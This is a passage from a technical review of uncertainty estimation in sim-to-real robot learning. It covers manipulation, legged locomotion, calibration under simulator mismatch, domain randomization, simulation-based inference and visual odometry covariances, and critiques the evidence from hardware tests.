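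Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues observed, both in simulation and on the real arm, that the policy tends to switch faces just before the final alignment, when it most needs an accurate position. This timing is more informative than the number of switches.

### The real arm

The uncertainty-aware policy ran on a KUKA arm with no further training. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 runs when only its own camera and pusher caused occlusions. When people blocked the view on purpose, it succeeded in all 10 runs with 5-second occlusions and in 7 of 10 when it could not see the box at all.

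These success rates are imprecise because they come from so few runs. The 95% interval for 19 successes in 20 runs is about 76% to 99%, so the result is consistent with the simulated 94% but also with 80%. For 7 of 10, the interval is about 40% to 89%. The runs also can't show whether the uncertainty input helped on hardware, because the other policies were tested only in simulation. Detecting a difference between 92% and 94% would take roughly 2,500 runs of each policy.

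Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues say they omitted a quantitative evaluation of the predicted uncertainty's accuracy because it would need a well-characterized system. That is a good reason for the real arm, but in the simulator the true pose was available for every test trajectory, so computing the normalized squared error or the coverage would have taken little extra work. The success rates don't show whether the predicted uncertainty is accurate, because the policy could have adapted just as well to standard deviations that were all three times too small.

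### Exploring until the estimate is good enough

A robot that gets only one attempt can't learn about an object by correcting its mistakes. *Poke and Strike* (Aoyama, Moura et al., 2025) studies an arm that strikes a puck towards a goal beyond its reach. The right strike depends on the puck's friction and centre of mass, and the arm can't try again once the puck has left the workspace.

Standard methods did badly in simulation. A student that imitated a privileged policy succeeded in only 23.0% of runs, because the privileged policy receives the friction as an input and so never pushes the puck to measure it. A policy with recurrent memory, trained on randomized pucks, learned exploratory pushes but succeeded in only 23.3% of runs. Aoyama and colleagues explain that the reward arrives only after the strike, which makes it difficult to credit the earlier push during training.

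They therefore split the job between two policies.

1. A task policy learns to strike with the true physical properties as input.
2. The researchers feed the finished task policy wrong values, one property at a time, and record how fast its success falls. The results set a tolerance for each property. The tolerances are tight for the friction of a sliding puck and for its centre of mass in one direction, and looser for the friction that holds a resting puck in place.
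3. An exploration policy learns to poke the puck. It earns its reward when every estimate is within its tolerance of the true value, which the simulator supplies. An ensemble of estimators, trained with the likelihood loss, learns alongside it.
4. On the robot the true error is unavailable, so the arm pokes until the predicted uncertainty of every property is below a threshold. It then strikes, using the last estimates.

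This reached a 90.1% success rate in simulation, with an average of less than 1.2 seconds of exploration. The separate tolerances were essential. When Aoyama and colleagues applied the loosest tolerance to every property, success fell to 47.3%. When they applied the tightest to every property, exploration reached its goal in only 8.0% of runs, because the robot had to measure even the unimportant properties precisely.

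Hu and colleagues object that rewarding robots for reducing uncertainty takes no account of the task. A robot looking for a toy may earn as much reward for checking the unseen back of a shelf as for checking a drawer where toys are usually kept. Setting tolerances from the task's success rate partly addresses this objection, since the robot stops measuring a property once further accuracy would hardly help it succeed.

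On the real arm, 8 of 9 strikes succeeded (95% interval about 57% to 98%) across three pucks with different undersides. The friction estimates settled at 0.09 for ball bearings, 0.12 for nylon and 0.15 for aluminium.

The switching rule uses a threshold fixed in simulation. If the predicted uncertainties on the real arm were half as large as they should be, the robot would strike too early.

Aoyama and colleagues set that threshold so that a chosen share of the successful simulated runs had lower uncertainty. This keeps the robot from exploring for long after it is ready, but it doesn't limit how many failures also fall below the threshold. If 95% of successes and 95% of failures did, the rule would be useless. They checked this by running the policies in a second physics simulator, PyBullet, where low uncertainty about the relevant properties was associated with success. That result supports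 the rule better than the nine strikes on hardware do.

A puck with a shifted centre of mass moved differently on the real table than in simulation. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that their method can handle unknown values of the simulator's parameters but not errors in its equations. If the equations are wrong, the estimator could assign high confidence to a parameter value that doesn't describe the real puck.

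### Telling the teacher what the student does not know

Using separate policies for exploration and action works when the two can happen one after the other. *Uncertainty-Sensitive Privileged Learning* (2025) instead changes the teacher so that a single policy learns both behaviors and the student can copy them.

An existing remedy for the mismatch between teacher and student is to lower the teacher's reward in situations where the student behaves differently, which pushes the teacher towards behaviour that the student can reproduce. But if the student can't see the box's true pose and should touch the box before pushing it, the teacher can't tell when to switch from touching to pushing. The true pose is the same before and after the touch. Only the student's knowledge has changed, and the teacher can't observe that.

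In the framework, a network reconstructs the privileged observations from what the student can observe and estimates how uncertain the reconstruction is. The teacher receives this uncertainty as an input, which gives it that missing information. The framework also blurs the teacher's privileged view and transforms its reward, so that the teacher benefits from actions that reduce the student's uncertainty.

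The blurring matters because a teacher that sees the box precisely has no use for a measure of the student's uncertainty. If the teacher's view of the box instead has an error as large as the student's, 3 cm before a touch and 3 mm after it, the teacher will usually miss a 1 cm target unless it touches the box first. It therefore learns to touch the box first, and the student can imitate it. The same change would solve Weihs and colleagues' four-door puzzle, because a teacher that can't see which unlocked door hides the prize would learn to enter the long code for the certain reward.

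Across nine tasks, the framework reduced the differences between teacher and student and outperformed the comparison methods at deployment. Visualizations of the runs show the student estimating its uncertainty accurately and the teacher adapting to it. The design depends on that accuracy, because if the predicted uncertainty is too small, the blur is too weak and the teacher again acts on information the student lacks.

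Hu and colleagues do without both a teacher and an uncertainty estimate. Their policy learns from the robot's own sensors, while the critic also receives extra sensors during training, such as a detector that locates the hidden object. The policy learns to repeat recorded actions, and each action $a$ has the weight

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{A(s, z, a)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $s$ is the true state, $z$ is a summary of what the robot has observed, and the advantage $A$ is how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that situation. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the better actions. The critic needs both $s$ and $z$. With $z$ as an input, it can learn that a toy in the drawer is worth more once the wrist camera has seen it, and turning the camera towards the drawer then gets a high weight.

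Hu and colleagues' method produced reliable searching in eight tasks, some simulated and some on real arms, and outperformed every alternative they tried. They train on the real robot because searching depends closely on what the sensors register, and cameras, depth sensors and touch are hard to simulate well enough. The two arm studies above are partial counterexamples, but both relied on simple signals. The pushing robot used marker positions and forces, and the striking robot used only the motion of the puck and arm.

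### How the policy changes the estimator's errors

Once a policy acts on an estimate, its behaviour affects how accurate the next estimate will be. In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained a Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, to walk while a network estimated the friction of the ground from the robot's recent motion. A policy that received the estimate as an input walked better than one that didn't, but the friction estimates made from its motion had larger errors.

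The proposed explanation is that friction is easier to estimate when a foot slips. The better policy avoids slipping on a wide range of surfaces, so the robot moves more similarly on ice and pavement. A well-calibrated uncertainty head should predict the resulting increase in friction error, which is not a sign of a defective network.

Training the estimator on recordings from a privileged policy creates a less obvious problem. Let $y$ be a hidden quantity, such as the position of the box at the start. After observations $o_0, \dots, o_t$ and actions $a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}$, Bayes' rule gives

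$$p(y \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(y)\,\prod_{k=0}^{t} p(o_k \mid y, \text{past})\,\prod_{k=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_k \mid y, \text{past}).$$

Given the same past, a policy that acts only on its own observations chooses the same actions whatever $y$ is, so the last product is the same for every $y$ and cancels. It doesn't cancel for a privileged policy, because the policy's actions reveal $y$.

Suppose the box is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a privileged policy moves the pusher to the correct side 95% of the time. An estimator trained on recordings of that policy learns that when the pusher moves left, there is a 95% chance that the box is on the left. On the robot, the policy has to guess. If it guesses left and moves the pusher there, the estimator gives a 95% probability that the box is on the left, when the actual probability is still 50%.

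The box-pushing estimator could have this error because the policies that generated its data had the true pose even while the sensor model hid the box. The untrained and half-trained policies among the 300 weaken the effect, since their movements reveal less about the box's pose. If the test trajectories came from the same privileged policies, the average error of 4.42 mm could also be too optimistic for a robot that acts on its own estimates. Running the estimator with the final policy in simulation and comparing its predicted and actual errors would show whether these problems occur.

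Aoyama and colleagues avoid the problem by collecting the estimator's data with the exploration policy, which doesn't receive the physical properties. They also retrain the estimator on fresh data at each update so that it stays accurate for the current behaviour. The reward for a given poke therefore changes as the estimator improves, so they chose a reinforcement learning method that learns only from the latest policy's data to keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues' map network also avoids the problem, because its training data came from terrain geometry and didn't include a privileged walker's movements.

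A policy can also exploit errors in the uncertainty signal, and how easily depends on where the signal enters training. The box-pushing system uses the uncertainty only as an input to the policy. A push that makes the estimator overconfident earns no reward unless the box reaches the target, so errors make the signal less useful, but training doesn't reward the policy for causing them.

Rewarding a policy for low predicted uncertainty favors actions whose error is underestimated. Suppose the robot can push an object in 20 ways, each with a true error of 5 mm. The uncertainty head's predictions are right on average but scatter around 5 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm. A policy that maximizes this reward picks the push with the lowest predicted error, about 3.1 mm on average. The true error is still 5 mm, so the head is badly overconfident about the push the robot uses, even though it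 looks well calibrated over all pushes. *Uncertainty-Sensitive Privileged Learning* could have this problem in principle, because its teacher benefits when the estimated uncertainty falls.

The simulator makes it possible to reward a small actual error during training instead of a small predicted one. Aoyama and colleagues do this for their exploration policy, and Margolis and colleagues add a similar reward for accurate friction estimates when training their walking robot. The walking robot learned to drag or swipe a foot along the ground, and its estimates were more accurate than those of both policies trained without the reward. A policy can't earn this reward by making a network overconfident, but it can still come to rely on details of simulated contact that don't match real ground.

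Margolis and colleagues checked that possibility with a dynamometer, which measures force. They used it to drag a weight made of the same material as the robot's feet over grass, gravel, dirt and pavement, and calculated friction from the force readings. The foot-swiping policy's estimates were much closer to these measurements than the estimates from the policy trained without the extra reward, and they ranked the surfaces correctly by slipperiness. The remaining error, which the paper attributes to a small sim-to-real gap in the robot's dynamics or the terrain model, did not prevent the comparison from providing direct evidence that an information-gathering movement learned in simulation can improve an estimate on real ground. The network outputs a single friction value with no predicted error, so the experiment could test only the accuracy of the estimate.

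## Why an estimate that is right in simulation can be wrong on the robot

An engineer can test an uncertainty head on a million new simulated episodes and confirm that its 90% intervals contain 90% of the true heights. But however many episodes she runs, she can't confirm in simulation that the intervals will be as good on the robot.

1. Training teaches the head the average squared error that follows each observation $o$ in the simulator, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[e^2 \mid o]$.
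2. The robot's terrain, sensors and movements produce a different mix of true states and observations. After the same observation, the average squared error on the robot is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[e^2 \mid o]$.
3. The predicted variance is therefore right on the robot only for observations where the two averages are equal.

Intervals need more than this. Their coverage carries over if the whole distribution of the error after each observation stays the same.

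On the robot, the mean normalized squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \text{real}}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[e^2 \mid o]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[e^2 \mid o]}\right].$$

If the ratio is 1 for every observation, the mean is 1 however often each observation occurs, so a change in how often the robot meets things it can recognize is harmless. A robot that trained mostly on open ground can then move to a building full of stairs and stay calibrated, because stairs look different from open ground and the head gives them a separate estimate. Calibration suffers when what lies behind the same observation changes. In the earlier example, 20% of the building's gaps hide a drop, compared with 5% in simulation. A gap looks the same in both places, so the head gives the same estimate, and the ratio at every gap in the building is 3.8.

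Even the harmless change is harmless only if the head learned the right value. If stairs appear in one simulated frame in 10,000, the training loss hardly depends on them, so a robot in a stairwell relies on estimates that the network was barely trained to get right. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) warns that networks trained on simulated data can have this problem, because real data can resemble cases that the simulator can produce but rarely does.

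### A camera that is 3 cm off

Suppose the head correctly predicts an error of 2 cm in simulation. On the real robot, the camera is slightly tilted, which makes every height estimate 3 cm too high. The average squared error is now $2^2 + 3^2 = 13$ cm², but the head still predicts 4 cm², so the normalized squared error is 3.25. The interval of two standard deviations, 4 cm each way, contained 95% of the errors in simulation but contains 69% on the robot, because the errors now centre on 3 cm instead of zero.

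The offset matters most where the head predicts the smallest errors. A 3 cm offset gives a normalized squared error of 10 at points with a predicted error of 1 cm, but only 1.2 at points with a predicted error of 7 cm. Combining measurements makes the problem worse. If the robot averages 25 independent readings of one point, the random error and the predicted error both shrink to 0.4 cm, but the offset stays at 3 cm, so the new interval almost never contains the true height.

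The offset can't be detected from the map alone, because a floor measured 3 cm too high looks the same as a floor that is 3 cm higher. Scientists who fit simulators to data have the same difficulty. They can add a term for the simulator's error, but *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) warns that the data often aren't enough to separate this term from the quantity they want to estimate.

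He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap from the Information Bottleneck Perspective*, prove a bound on how much reward such errors can cost a policy that acts on predicted privileged values. Apart from a term for what the history can't reveal, the loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the factor by which each later reward counts for less. The mismatch $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the predicted and true distributions give to any event, in the worst case over histories. The bound confirms that the distribution of the hidden state given the history is what matters, but it is too loose to certify a robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is 19,800 $r_{\max}$, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 $r_{\max}$.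 The bound is informative only if $\epsilon$ is below about 1%, and for the askew camera it is 55%.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

An ensemble will not reveal such a problem, however many networks it has, if they all learned from a simulator with a straight camera. Their predictions will share the 3 cm error and still agree with one another.

Disagreement between networks can rise when an input is unlike anything in training, because the training data didn't determine how they should respond to it. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025) demonstrated this on a small problem in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*. Five networks learned to estimate one number $\theta$ from ten measurements, each equal to $\theta$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On new data of the same kind, the networks' answers differed by at most about 0.37 of their stated standard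 deviation. Alvey and colleagues then added a smooth bump to the ten measurements, which the simulator never produced. Disagreement began to grow once the bump was about 0.013 high, or 1.3 times the standard deviation of the noise.

Adding 0.03 to all ten measurements instead would have made the data look like ordinary data for a larger $\theta$. The correct standard deviation for $\theta$ is $0.01/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.003$, so the networks would have given similar answers that were all more than nine standard deviations off. Alvey and colleagues report that a classical goodness-of-fit test detects the bump at about the same size, but that test would also miss the constant shift, because the scatter around the average doesn't change.

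The reflective floor that Miki and colleagues' robot mapped as a trench is similar to the constant shift, because the input is familiar from simulation but has a different cause on the robot. The askew camera may be easier to detect if the networks also receive joint measurements. If a foot keeps landing 3 cm below the mapped ground, the networks receive a combination of map and joint measurements that a simulator with a straight camera rarely produces. Even then, their estimated uncertainty may not rise. In the experiment by Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, the ensemble's members gave similar predictions for inputs well outside their training range.

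### Evidence from simulation-based inference

Researchers in other sciences also train networks on simulated data to estimate uncertainty, and they have measured how these networks fail. For example, an epidemiologist may want to know which values of the infection rate and other parameters make a simulated outbreak fit the recorded cases. In simulation-based inference, she draws parameter values from a prior distribution, simulates data for each, and trains a network on the pairs to output a probability distribution over the parameters. This output approximates the posterior, the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for the parameters once the data is known. Researchers call the method amortized if one trained network can handle any new dataset. An uncertainty head is a simple version that outputs a Gaussian over terrain heights.

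Schmitt and colleagues show where the simulator enters the training loss. The goal is a network $q$ that is accurate on average over real data. Because there is too little real data with known parameters $\theta$, training instead minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta, x)\sim \text{sim}}\left[-\log q(\theta \mid x)\right],$$

an average over simulated data $x$. A network can reach the minimum of this loss and still be wrong on real data.

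Networks can be overconfident even when the simulator is perfect. In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested the main methods on seven problems, from a queue of customers to the collision of two black holes. They drew the training and test data from the same simulator, so any error had to come from the inference. On at least one problem, each method gave credible regions that were too small, so they contained the true values less often than they should have. This was usually worse with few simulations, but even the largest training sets, of about 131,000 simulations, did not always prevent it. Averaging five networks trained on the same data consistently made the regions contain the true values more often, though sometimes still not often enough.

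Overconfidence within the simulator is the more manageable part of the problem for a robot. A simulator can supply a lot of training data (Zhang and colleagues trained their map network on 54 million frames), and an engineer can detect any remaining overconfidence by running new simulated episodes. Those episodes can't expose the gap between simulator and reality, which Hermans and colleagues explicitly do not address.

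Schmitt and colleagues tested networks on data that deviated from the simulator in known ways. In one experiment, a network estimated five parameters of a model of human decision-making from reaction times. They replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, slow responses from a wandering mind, or both. For each of 100 datasets, they compared the network's answer with that of a slow sampling algorithm that computes the posterior under the same simulator. The median distance between the two was 0.25 on clean data, 0.55 with slow responses, 1.90 with both kinds, and 2.66 with fast guesses.

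These figures measure only part of the error. The sampling algorithm also assumes the wrong simulator, so its answer can be wrong even though it follows correctly from that assumption. The network's answer differed from the algorithm's because the network had not been trained on data of this kind. According to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software package for amortized inference, the network's output may then no longer correspond to any consistent update of beliefs, which undermines the meaning of its stated uncertainty. The askew camera causes only the error that comes from assuming the wrong simulator, because the heights it produces resemble those in the network's training data. A lens flare that the simulator can't produce could cause both kinds of error.

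A network can also discard the evidence that its uncertainty is wrong. In another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues, a network estimated the two coordinates of a point from 100 noisy measurements. When it compressed the measurements to two numbers, the minimum for this task, a change in the noise didn't show up in those numbers and hardly affected the estimates. But a network that keeps only the average of each coordinate can't adjust its stated error when the noise gets stronger. If the noise triples from 1 to 3, the typical error of each average rises from 0.1 to 0.3, while the stated error stays at 0.1. When the network kept four numbers instead of two, the change did show up in them, but the estimates got worse. A robot's belief can lose signs of noise in the same way if the noise never varied in the simulator.

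One response is to give the simulator an explicit model of its own errors. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) tested this on four problems with deliberately wrong simulators, with 1,000 test cases each. Both versions with an error model gave more cautious coverage than the plain method and tended to give the true parameters a higher probability. The error model was itself wrong in all four problems, so even a rough allowance for unknown errors was better than none. However, in *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference* (2023), a related method was better calibrated than its standard counterpart but still overconfident on some contaminated data.

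Other methods learn the mismatch from real data. *Inductive Domain Transfer In Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) describes one, RoPE (Wehenkel et al., 2024), which adapts the network using a small set of real observations whose parameters are known. Such pairs are typically unavailable where people need the method, according to *MA-SBI* (2026). For a robot, they would be observations paired with the true heights, which it can't measure.

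### Randomization as a prior

Domain randomization varies a simulator's settings during training, which serves as a rough model of the simulator's errors. The ranges the engineer chooses for those settings define a prior distribution over possible robots and worlds, and the uncertainty head learns the average error over that prior. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) points out that using fixed ranges relies on already knowing how uncertain the settings are.

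Suppose the engineer gives each simulated robot its own constant camera offset, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. If terrain heights vary much more than the sensor errors, the best estimate is still the measured height, and the head learns to predict an error of $\sqrt{4 + \tau^2}$ cm. The table shows what happens on a real robot with an offset of 3 cm.

| Spread of simulated offsets, $\tau$ | Predicted error | Normalized squared error on the robot | Coverage of two-standard-deviation intervals |
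|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 2.0 cm | 3.25 | 69% |
| 1 cm | 2.2 cm | 2.6 | 77% |
| 3 cm | 3.6 cm | 1.0 | 98% |
| 10 cm | 10.2 cm | 0.13 | 100% |

The narrow randomization ranges give small stated errors that don't hold on this robot. The widest range gives a stated error that does hold, but it is more than half the height of a normal stair. A policy trained with such imprecise estimates will probably be overly cautious, and He and colleagues note that randomization typically makes policies too conservative.

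Even with a well-chosen range, the intervals are calibrated only on average over many robots. With $\tau = 3$ cm, they cover 95% of cases across robots whose offsets follow the training distribution, but almost 100% on a robot with no offset and 73% on one with an offset of 6 cm. A laboratory with one robot has only one offset from this distribution, and that offset stays the same from step to step.

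A policy with memory can do better because it can estimate the offset by comparing the map with its own footfalls. If each comparison has an independent error of 3 cm, eight of them determine the offset to within about 1 cm. A network trained with $\tau = 10$ cm can then reduce its predicted error from 10.2 to 2.3 cm, so the wide training range adds little to its predicted error after a few steps. A network trained with $\tau = 1$ cm corrects only 1.4 cm of the 3 cm offset after the same eight footfalls, because offsets that large were rare in its training.

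An estimator can infer a simulator setting from the robot's history only if that setting affects the history in a distinct way. *BayesSim* (2019) uses recorded motion to replace the engineer's prior over the settings with a posterior. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, describes a test using this method in which several different combinations of settings could explain the same recorded motion.

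### An estimator that lost accuracy under randomization

Tests on a real quadruped have shown that widening the prior can have a drawback. In *Legged Robot State Estimation With Invariant Extended Kalman Filter*, Youm, Oh and colleagues (2024) trained a network entirely in simulation to estimate the body velocity and foot contacts of the robot Raibo from its joint and inertial sensors. A Kalman filter then used these outputs as measurements. The filter keeps a running estimate of the robot's motion and corrects it with each new measurement, giving more weight to measurements with a smaller stated variance.

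Raibo walked for one to one and a half minutes on each of four surfaces while 12 motion-capture cameras measured its true position. The filter's position error averaged 0.20 m across the surfaces, compared with 0.53 m for a filter that detected contacts from the forces on the feet. Adding a rule for handling slips to both filters reduced the errors to 0.19 m and 0.31 m.

The version that produced these results was trained on varied terrain and friction, but its training did not randomize properties such as the robot's own dimensions and masses. Randomizing those properties as well made the position and velocity estimates worse on every surface.

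| Surface | Position error, without and with randomization | Velocity error, without and with randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Flat floor | 0.21 m, 0.36 m | 0.076 m/s, 0.086 m/s |
| Logs and bricks | 0.18 m, 0.31 m | 0.088 m/s, 0.093 m/s |
| Soft mats | 0.25 m, 0.44 m | 0.080 m/s, 0.083 m/s |
| Slippery powder | 0.18 m, 0.19 m | 0.069 m/s, 0.088 m/s |

Youm and colleagues write that randomization can reduce accuracy once the robot model is accurate enough. That fits the view of randomization as a prior, since an engineer who already knows the robot's masses gains nothing by training the network for other masses. The network had a memory and could in principle have inferred the masses from the motion, but evidently it didn't infer them well enough to recover the lost accuracy. The evidence comes from one robot and four recordings, though the errors are averaged over five separately trained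 networks.

Ji and colleagues found the opposite with their controller, which shook on the real Mini Cheetah when trained without randomization. The two results are compatible because a wide prior helps a policy stay stable under conditions nobody foresaw, but mainly makes an estimator on a well-modelled robot less precise.

Longer training also raised the position error on the flat floor, from 0.36 m after 200 iterations to 1.38 m after 1,000, in a version that passed only the contact estimates to the filter. Youm and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the simulator. The network may well have learned details of simulated contact that hold in every new episode but are false on the robot. It probably didn't just memorize a fixed dataset, because the simulator generated new walks at every iteration. If it did learn such details, a test on new simulated episodes would have favoured the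 longer training.

The network does not output a variance for its velocity estimate, so the researchers set one by hand. They chose $10^{-5.5}$, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0018 m/s. On the flat floor, the network's velocity errors had a standard deviation of 0.039 to 0.047 m/s, depending on the direction. The hand-set standard deviation was therefore more than 20 times too small, which gives a normalized squared error of roughly 500 to 700.

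The filter could still estimate positions well, because those estimates depend only on the ratios between the variances it uses. Multiplying all of the variances by 100 would leave every position estimate unchanged and make every stated standard deviation ten times larger. An engineer can therefore tune the variances until the robot's estimated path is accurate without learning how large the real errors are.

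Raibo's velocity estimate also had a small constant offset. When the robot stood still, the network output a velocity on the order of 0.001 m/s, which adds up to about 6 cm of drift per minute. Youm and colleagues solved this by ignoring the network's velocity whenever it was below 0.1 m/s. A Gaussian variance would have been the wrong way to model this offset, because a filter treats errors modeled that way as independent from one moment to the next, so that they average out over time.

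### Features the simulator lacks

Randomization can only vary what the simulator contains, so no choice of range will produce mirror-like floors if nobody has modelled them. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) study such gaps in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They define a blind spot as an observation for which the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real state that produces it. Their example is a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. It can't distinguish an ambulance from a large white car, so it drives on when it should pull over.

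They argue that uncertainty estimates mislead in such places because the agent is confident there and wrong. They propose learning from an "oracle", a person or a better-equipped system that can recognize the missing feature.

1. The agent collects feedback in the real environment. With corrections, the oracle monitors the agent and marks each planned action as acceptable or not. With demonstrations, the oracle does the task itself, and the agent records where its own action would have differed.
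2. A statistical algorithm estimates how reliable the labels are and decides which of the visited observations are blind spots.
3. A classifier learns to predict the probability of a blind spot for observations that the agent hasn't visited.
4. During later use, the agent asks the oracle for an action whenever this probability exceeds a threshold.

The second step is necessary because a single action labeled unacceptable proves that an observation is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable ones proves that it is safe. For example, if one in ten floors with a certain appearance is really glass, a robot has a 12% chance of crossing 20 of them without meeting any glass. Labels from demonstrations are also ambiguous when the oracle's action differs from the robot's, since the two actions may be equally good.

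Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple video games. In one, the agent steers a bird between pipes. The "real" version has copper and steel pipes that require different flight paths, but the agent can't observe the material. An agent that never asked for help scored −316 on average, and one that always asked scored 12.7. With a classifier trained on corrections, the agent scored −125 while asking 14% of the time. With one trained on demonstrations, it scored −373 in one setting, which was worse than never asking. The oracle giving the demonstrations had always flown low near the dangerous pipes, so the agent never learned that flying high there was a mistake.

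Corrections also miss the worst states, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches them. In the other game, which involves catching fruit, labels from randomly chosen states gave the most accurate classifiers. This is hardly practical on a physical robot, since someone would have to place it in dangerous situations at random.

The fruit game also showed that a better classifier can lead to worse behaviour. The classifier separated blind spots from safe observations only slightly better than chance when the demonstrations came from a perfect oracle, but very well when they came from an oracle whose actions were merely acceptable, because the labels were more varied. Yet the agent's score fell from 45 to −10. The method had underestimated how common blind spots are and set the threshold too high, so the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. When Ramakrishnan and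 colleagues supplied the true share of blind spots, the better classifier also gave the better score, which means that its ranking of observations was good and only the scale of its estimates was wrong.

The two "real" worlds and the oracle in these experiments were all simulated. A person supervising a robot would respond late and make mistakes. The method also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe, as ambulances tend to be large. A mirror-like floor may meet this condition if it occurs mostly in lobbies, where the map also shows long straight walls. The askew camera does not, because it shifts every height by the same 3 cm, so the classifier has no feature that separates bad observations from good ones.

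## What has been measured on physical hardware

A simulator can't show how far it differs from the real world, so testing whether an uncertainty estimate is right on a robot requires data from real sensors. Researchers have offered four types of evidence, from weakest to strongest: sensible behaviour, task success, better results when the estimate is used to weight a sensor's readings, and coverage measured against an external reference such as motion capture.

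### What each grade can show

A robot behaves sensibly when it responds suitably to missing information, as ANYmal did when it stayed on the box. This behaviour shows that a response learned in simulation carried over to hardware. It is only weak evidence that the uncertainty estimates are the right size, because the robot might behave the same way if they were half or three times the correct size.

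Researchers measure task success by repeating a task and counting the successes, as with the arm that pushed a box to its target in 19 of 20 runs. The count depends on the whole system, including the estimate, the policy and the robot's chances to correct its mistakes. To show that the uncertainty contributed, the researchers would have to repeat the trials without it.

A weighting test isolates that contribution by comparing measurements weighted by their predicted variance with measurements given fixed weights. An improvement over fixed weights doesn't show that the predicted variance has the right scale. Suppose a camera measures a height with an error of 2 cm and a foot measures it with an independent error of 4 cm. Equal weights give a combined error of 2.2 cm, and the correct weights give 1.8 cm. If the uncertainty head outputs 1 cm for the camera, the combined error is 1.9 cm. If it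 outputs zero, the combined error is 2.0 cm, which is still lower than with equal weights, so no amount of overconfidence in the camera would make the test fail in this example.

Measuring coverage tests the predicted errors directly. Researchers log each estimate with its predicted error, measure the true value with an independent instrument, and count how often the interval around the estimate contains the true value. The instrument has to be much more accurate than the robot. If a head correctly predicts an error of 1 cm and the instrument has an error of 0.5 cm, the normalized squared error comes out at 1.25 instead of 1.

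The test also needs many independent cases. A robot that stands at one gap for a minute and updates its map 50 times a second produces 3,000 predictions, but they all describe the same piece of floor, so they are not independent. With 20 different gaps, calibrated 90% intervals should contain about 18 of the true heights, but a head whose intervals contain the true height only 76% of the time would still reach 18 or more about 11% of the time.

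### Matching points between images

Visual odometry estimates a camera's motion by matching points between successive images. It suits these tests well because a renderer can compute how every pixel moved, and public recordings from real drones and cars include a measured path.

In *MAC-VO*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an uncertainty head for this task on TartanAir, a collection of synthetic scenes. Their system uses a stereo camera.

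1. A network estimates how far each pixel moved between two frames and predicts a variance for the horizontal and vertical parts of that movement. The negative log-likelihood loss trains the variance against the true movement.
2. A filter discards pixels whose uncertainty is more than 1.5 times the median for the frame.
3. The system turns the remaining pixels into points in space, each with a full covariance matrix. The matrix links the three axes, because an error in depth moves a point along the line of sight and so changes all of its coordinates together.
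4. An optimizer finds the camera motion that best aligns the matched points, giving less weight to points with a larger covariance.

Removing parts of the system on a difficult synthetic test set gave these average errors per frame:

| Version | Translation error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.4 cm | 0.14° |
| Random choice of points | 1.9 cm | 0.23° |
| Covariances rescaled separately in each frame | 2.0 cm | 0.23° |
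| Diagonal covariances only | 4.6 cm | 0.30° |
| Equal weights | 6.8 cm | 0.38° |
| Equal weights and random choice of points | 7.4 cm | 0.52° |

The learned weights cut the translation error by almost four fifths, but removing the correlations between axes from the covariance matrix eliminates about three fifths of that gain. Rescaling each frame separately also reduces accuracy somewhat, which shows that the sizes of the covariances need to be consistent from one frame to the next. None of these comparisons tests the absolute scale, because the filter compares each pixel with the median, and multiplying every covariance by 100 would leave the best camera motion unchanged.

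Qiu and colleagues then ran the same network, without retraining, on real recordings. On EuRoC, a set of 11 drone flights, its translation error matched that of the leading system and its rotation error was about 10% lower. On the KITTI recordings from a car, its translation error was 53% lower than that of other odometry methods. These results compare complete systems, and all the ablations used synthetic images, so the learned covariance's contribution to accuracy on real recordings was not measured.

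### Predicted and measured pose errors

A later system provides a more direct check. Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-I²*, took the covariances of the matched points and calculated from them how uncertain the camera's estimated pose should be:

$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}} \approx \left(\sum_i J_i^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} J_i\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance for matched point $i$, and $J_i$ describes how a small change in the pose would shift that point's alignment error. Unlike the best camera motion, the pose covariance depends on the absolute scale of the $\Sigma_i$. If every $\Sigma_i$ is 100 times too small, the pose covariance is also 100 times too small.

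Fei and colleagues grouped the pose estimates on EuRoC by predicted uncertainty and computed the average measured error in each group. The averages closely followed the predictions for both translation and rotation, although the uncertainty network had trained only on synthetic images. The formula for pose uncertainty treats the errors of different points as independent, so its predictions should have been too small if motion blur had shifted most points in the same direction. Since the predictions matched the measured errors closely, shared errors of this kind were probably minor in these flights.

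This comes close to measuring calibration, but neither a group's average error nor a correct variance determines how often an interval contains the truth. The result also comes from one set of recordings.

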